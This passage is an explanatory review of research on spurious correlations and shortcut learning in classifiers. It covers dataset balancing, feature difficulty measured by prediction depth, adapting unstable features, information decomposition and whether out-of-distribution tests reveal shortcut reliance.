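Each word appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model can still memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but each of the four texts would then appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. More generally, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps enough signal to learn from.

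They doubt that anyone should want such a dataset. Writers leave most of the context unstated, and readers fill it in with what is usually true. For example, readers assume that someone who receives a gift is happy and that "the president" means the current one. These assumptions fail in some contexts, but a reader without them would understand much less.

Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." It doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, yet the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. The usual meanings of these words could justify leaning towards "positive", but not near-certainty. Schwartz and Stanovsky would let models abstain or ask for more information in such cases.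 They chose the sentence themselves, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They make an exception for social stereotypes. Guessing a person's profession from their gender can do harm even when the guess is often right, so they support discouraging the model from having a default in such cases. They also accept that balancing can improve generalisation, but they object to the goal of removing every correlation.

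### Spurious features that are harder than the core ones

A feature that is irrelevant to the task can be perfectly correlated with the label in training and still not harm the model. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) propose that a spurious feature is harmful only if the model finds it easier to learn than the core feature. Formally, the feature is harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task harder.

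An image's difficulty is measured here by its prediction depth. At each layer of a network, the test image's label is predicted from the labels of the training images that produce the most similar internal activity. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this predicted label no longer changes, and a lower depth means an easier image.

Shah and colleagues had shown that networks rely on a simple digit rather than a photograph of a vehicle when the two always occur together. Murali and colleagues used similar two-part images but varied which part was easier. The top image was spurious and the bottom one was core, and both matched the label perfectly in training. After training, Murali and colleagues blanked out the top image to test whether the network could classify from the core image alone. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

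| Spurious image | Core image | Accuracy on the core image alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0 |
| Digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8 |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3 |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5 |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5 |
| Japanese character with white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.8 |

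Networks did almost perfectly when the spurious image was the harder one and were usually close to guessing when it was easier. The last row is less clear, as its results varied by about 20 points between runs. The blank half was an equally unusual input in every row, so it can't explain the contrast.

This is good evidence about which feature a network will come to rely on, but weaker evidence about whether that reliance leads to failure, because the test removed the spurious feature by design. In the rows with high accuracy, the network had not used the spurious image, so the image did no harm and an intervention test would have given it a low score.

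Difficulty also depends on the model. Suppose every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A position-sensitive network can learn the patch without using the digit. A network that processes small pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position cannot use the patch.

Murali and colleagues also trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients whose collapsed lungs had been treated with a chest drain and 0.74 for those without a drain, measured against the same healthy patients. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the network detecting drains. Many images already had a very low prediction depth after the first pass through the training data. Murali and colleagues recommend suspicion when a task that is hard for radiologists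 appears easy for a network. On an easy task, low depth would be weak evidence of a spurious feature, because a simple core feature also has a low depth.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) score the difficulty of core and spurious features separately and use these scores to choose training examples. A standard model trained on as little as 10% of the original data then outperformed leading methods for reducing spurious correlations.

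### Using an unstable feature safely

Even strong reliance on a spurious feature need not be harmful if the model can relearn how the feature relates to the label at each new site. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature stable if its relationship with the label is the same at every site, and unstable otherwise. Discarding every unstable feature makes a model safer but loses information. The paper proves that a model can instead relearn how to use an unstable feature without labels from the new site, provided that the stable feature keeps its relationship with the label, is informative at the new site, and is independent of the unstable feature among examples with the same label.

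Suppose half of the patients at a new hospital are ill, and diagnosing by the lesion's shape is right for 75% of the ill patients and 75% of the healthy ones. We don't know what a tag means at this hospital. We first give every patient a provisional diagnosis based on the shape, and find that 30% of tagged patients count as ill. Because the provisional diagnoses contain errors at a known rate, we can correct for them:

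true share = (provisional share + accuracy for healthy − 1) / (accuracy for healthy + accuracy for ill − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10

Only 10% of tagged patients are ill, so a tag at this hospital is strong evidence of health. The combined log odds are the sum of the log odds from the two features, minus the log odds of the base rate, which are zero here. For an irregular lesion with a tag, the odds of disease are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 0.25. (The paper's version assigns the provisional labels at random, in proportion to the predicted probabilities, but the correction has the same form.)

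In a simulation with similar numbers, the unstable feature agreed with the label 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets but only 10% in the test set. Standard training gave 9.9% accuracy. Using only the stable feature gave about 75%, and adapting the unstable feature raised this to 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gains on real images were smaller. For sketches of objects, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%, and on a medical dataset all methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

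A standard classifier and an adapted one could both respond strongly to the tag at the new hospital, but only the standard one would be wrong nine times out of ten, so the size of the response would not distinguish them. Most classifiers, however, keep using a feature the way they learned to in training, so an unstable feature remains a risk for them.

### Unique, redundant and joint information

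How strongly a dataset favors using a spurious feature depends on what information the core feature already provides. Information theory can distinguish datasets that differ in this way before anyone trains a model, for example with Williams and Beer's decomposition into unique, redundant and joint (synergistic) information. The table gives these parts in bits for three hypothetical datasets in which half of the patients are ill and the two features together always reveal which ones.

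| Dataset | Unique to shape | Unique to tag | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and tag both always match the disease | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the tag matches, and the shape is unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease when exactly one is present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first dataset, a perfect classifier could use either feature. Which one it learns may depend on which is easier to learn, and the data alone can't show which one it used. In the second, any accurate classifier must use the tag and will fail where the tag doesn't predict the label. In the third, it must use both features. The tag alone provides 1 bit of information about the label in each of the first two datasets, but an accurate classifier has to rely on it only in the second.

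These examples are simple because all but one of the parts are zero. In general, researchers can measure only three quantities: the information from the shape, from the tag and from both. Three measurements are too few to determine four unknown parts, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy, and different definitions can give different answers.

*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition to measure how spurious a dataset is. The method separates the images into core and spurious parts, compresses them and estimates the four quantities. On six benchmark datasets, the measure agreed with the worst-group accuracy of models trained on the data, which is the accuracy on the group a model handles worst, such as water birds on land. This supports the idea that the data influence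 which models fail. But someone must first decide which part of the image is core, and the measure is the same for any two models trained on the same data.

*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal et al., 2025) applies the same theory to individual features. It replaces each feature's single importance value with three numbers: the information the feature shares with the label, its contribution to joint information, and how much of its information is redundant.

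### Shortcut reliance and accuracy on new datasets

Researchers usually look for harm with an out-of-distribution test, which runs the model on a dataset from another source. Many assume that a model that does well on this test doesn't rely on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* for ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a passage from a given text.

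They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's own test questions into those a given shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column of the table gives the average drop in accuracy for a model trained on each dataset and tested for the same shortcuts.

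| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (same source as training) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Two unrelated rankings of ten models would often have a τ of 0.25 or −0.25 by chance. The figures for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are therefore consistent with no relationship, and the differences among the top four mean little. Three of the other datasets did reflect shortcut reliance, but so did ordinary accuracy on SQuAD. This may be because stronger models do better on most tests, including questions that no shortcut can solve.

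The choice of test could change which model a developer picks. A version of T5 had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% when the shortcuts didn't work, compared with 3.6% for the model that relied on them least.

The last column suggests that a test can miss a shortcut because the shortcut often works in the test dataset too. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts far more than the SQuAD model did, so a model that uses one could even gain accuracy on those datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual text formats in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also matter.

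Neither measurement can replace the other. A model can score well on a new dataset by relying on a shortcut that also works there, and a model that relies little on five known shortcuts can still fail because of an unknown shortcut or for some unrelated reason. Rankings also differed among the five shortcuts. Average accuracy on the other datasets agreed well with reliance on distance from the question's words (0.78) but poorly with reliance on answer length (0.20).

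### From a high score to a judgement of harm

Suppose an auditor switches off the hospital tag and the output of the original hypothetical classifier falls by 0.3. The same fall could be correct if the feature were the word "not", so the auditor first needs to know whether the right answer depends on the feature. The right answer doesn't depend on the hospital tag, but the tag still makes predictions more accurate if it is as informative where doctors use the classifier as it was in training.

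At a hospital that uses no tags, the classifier outputs a probability of disease of 0.6 for irregular lesions and 0.1 for regular ones. If 75% of patients with irregular lesions and 25% of those with regular ones have the disease, both outputs are 0.15 too low. A doctor who diagnoses disease whenever the output is above 0.5 would still be right for 75% of patients in each group, the same as with the correct probabilities. But a screening programme that follows up everyone above 0.2 would send home every patient with a regular lesion, although a quarter of them have the disease.

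The auditor can't predict either outcome from the fall of 0.3. Predicting them requires the cut-off that doctors will apply and enough diagnosed patients from the new hospital in each group to compare the model's outputs with the actual rates of disease.
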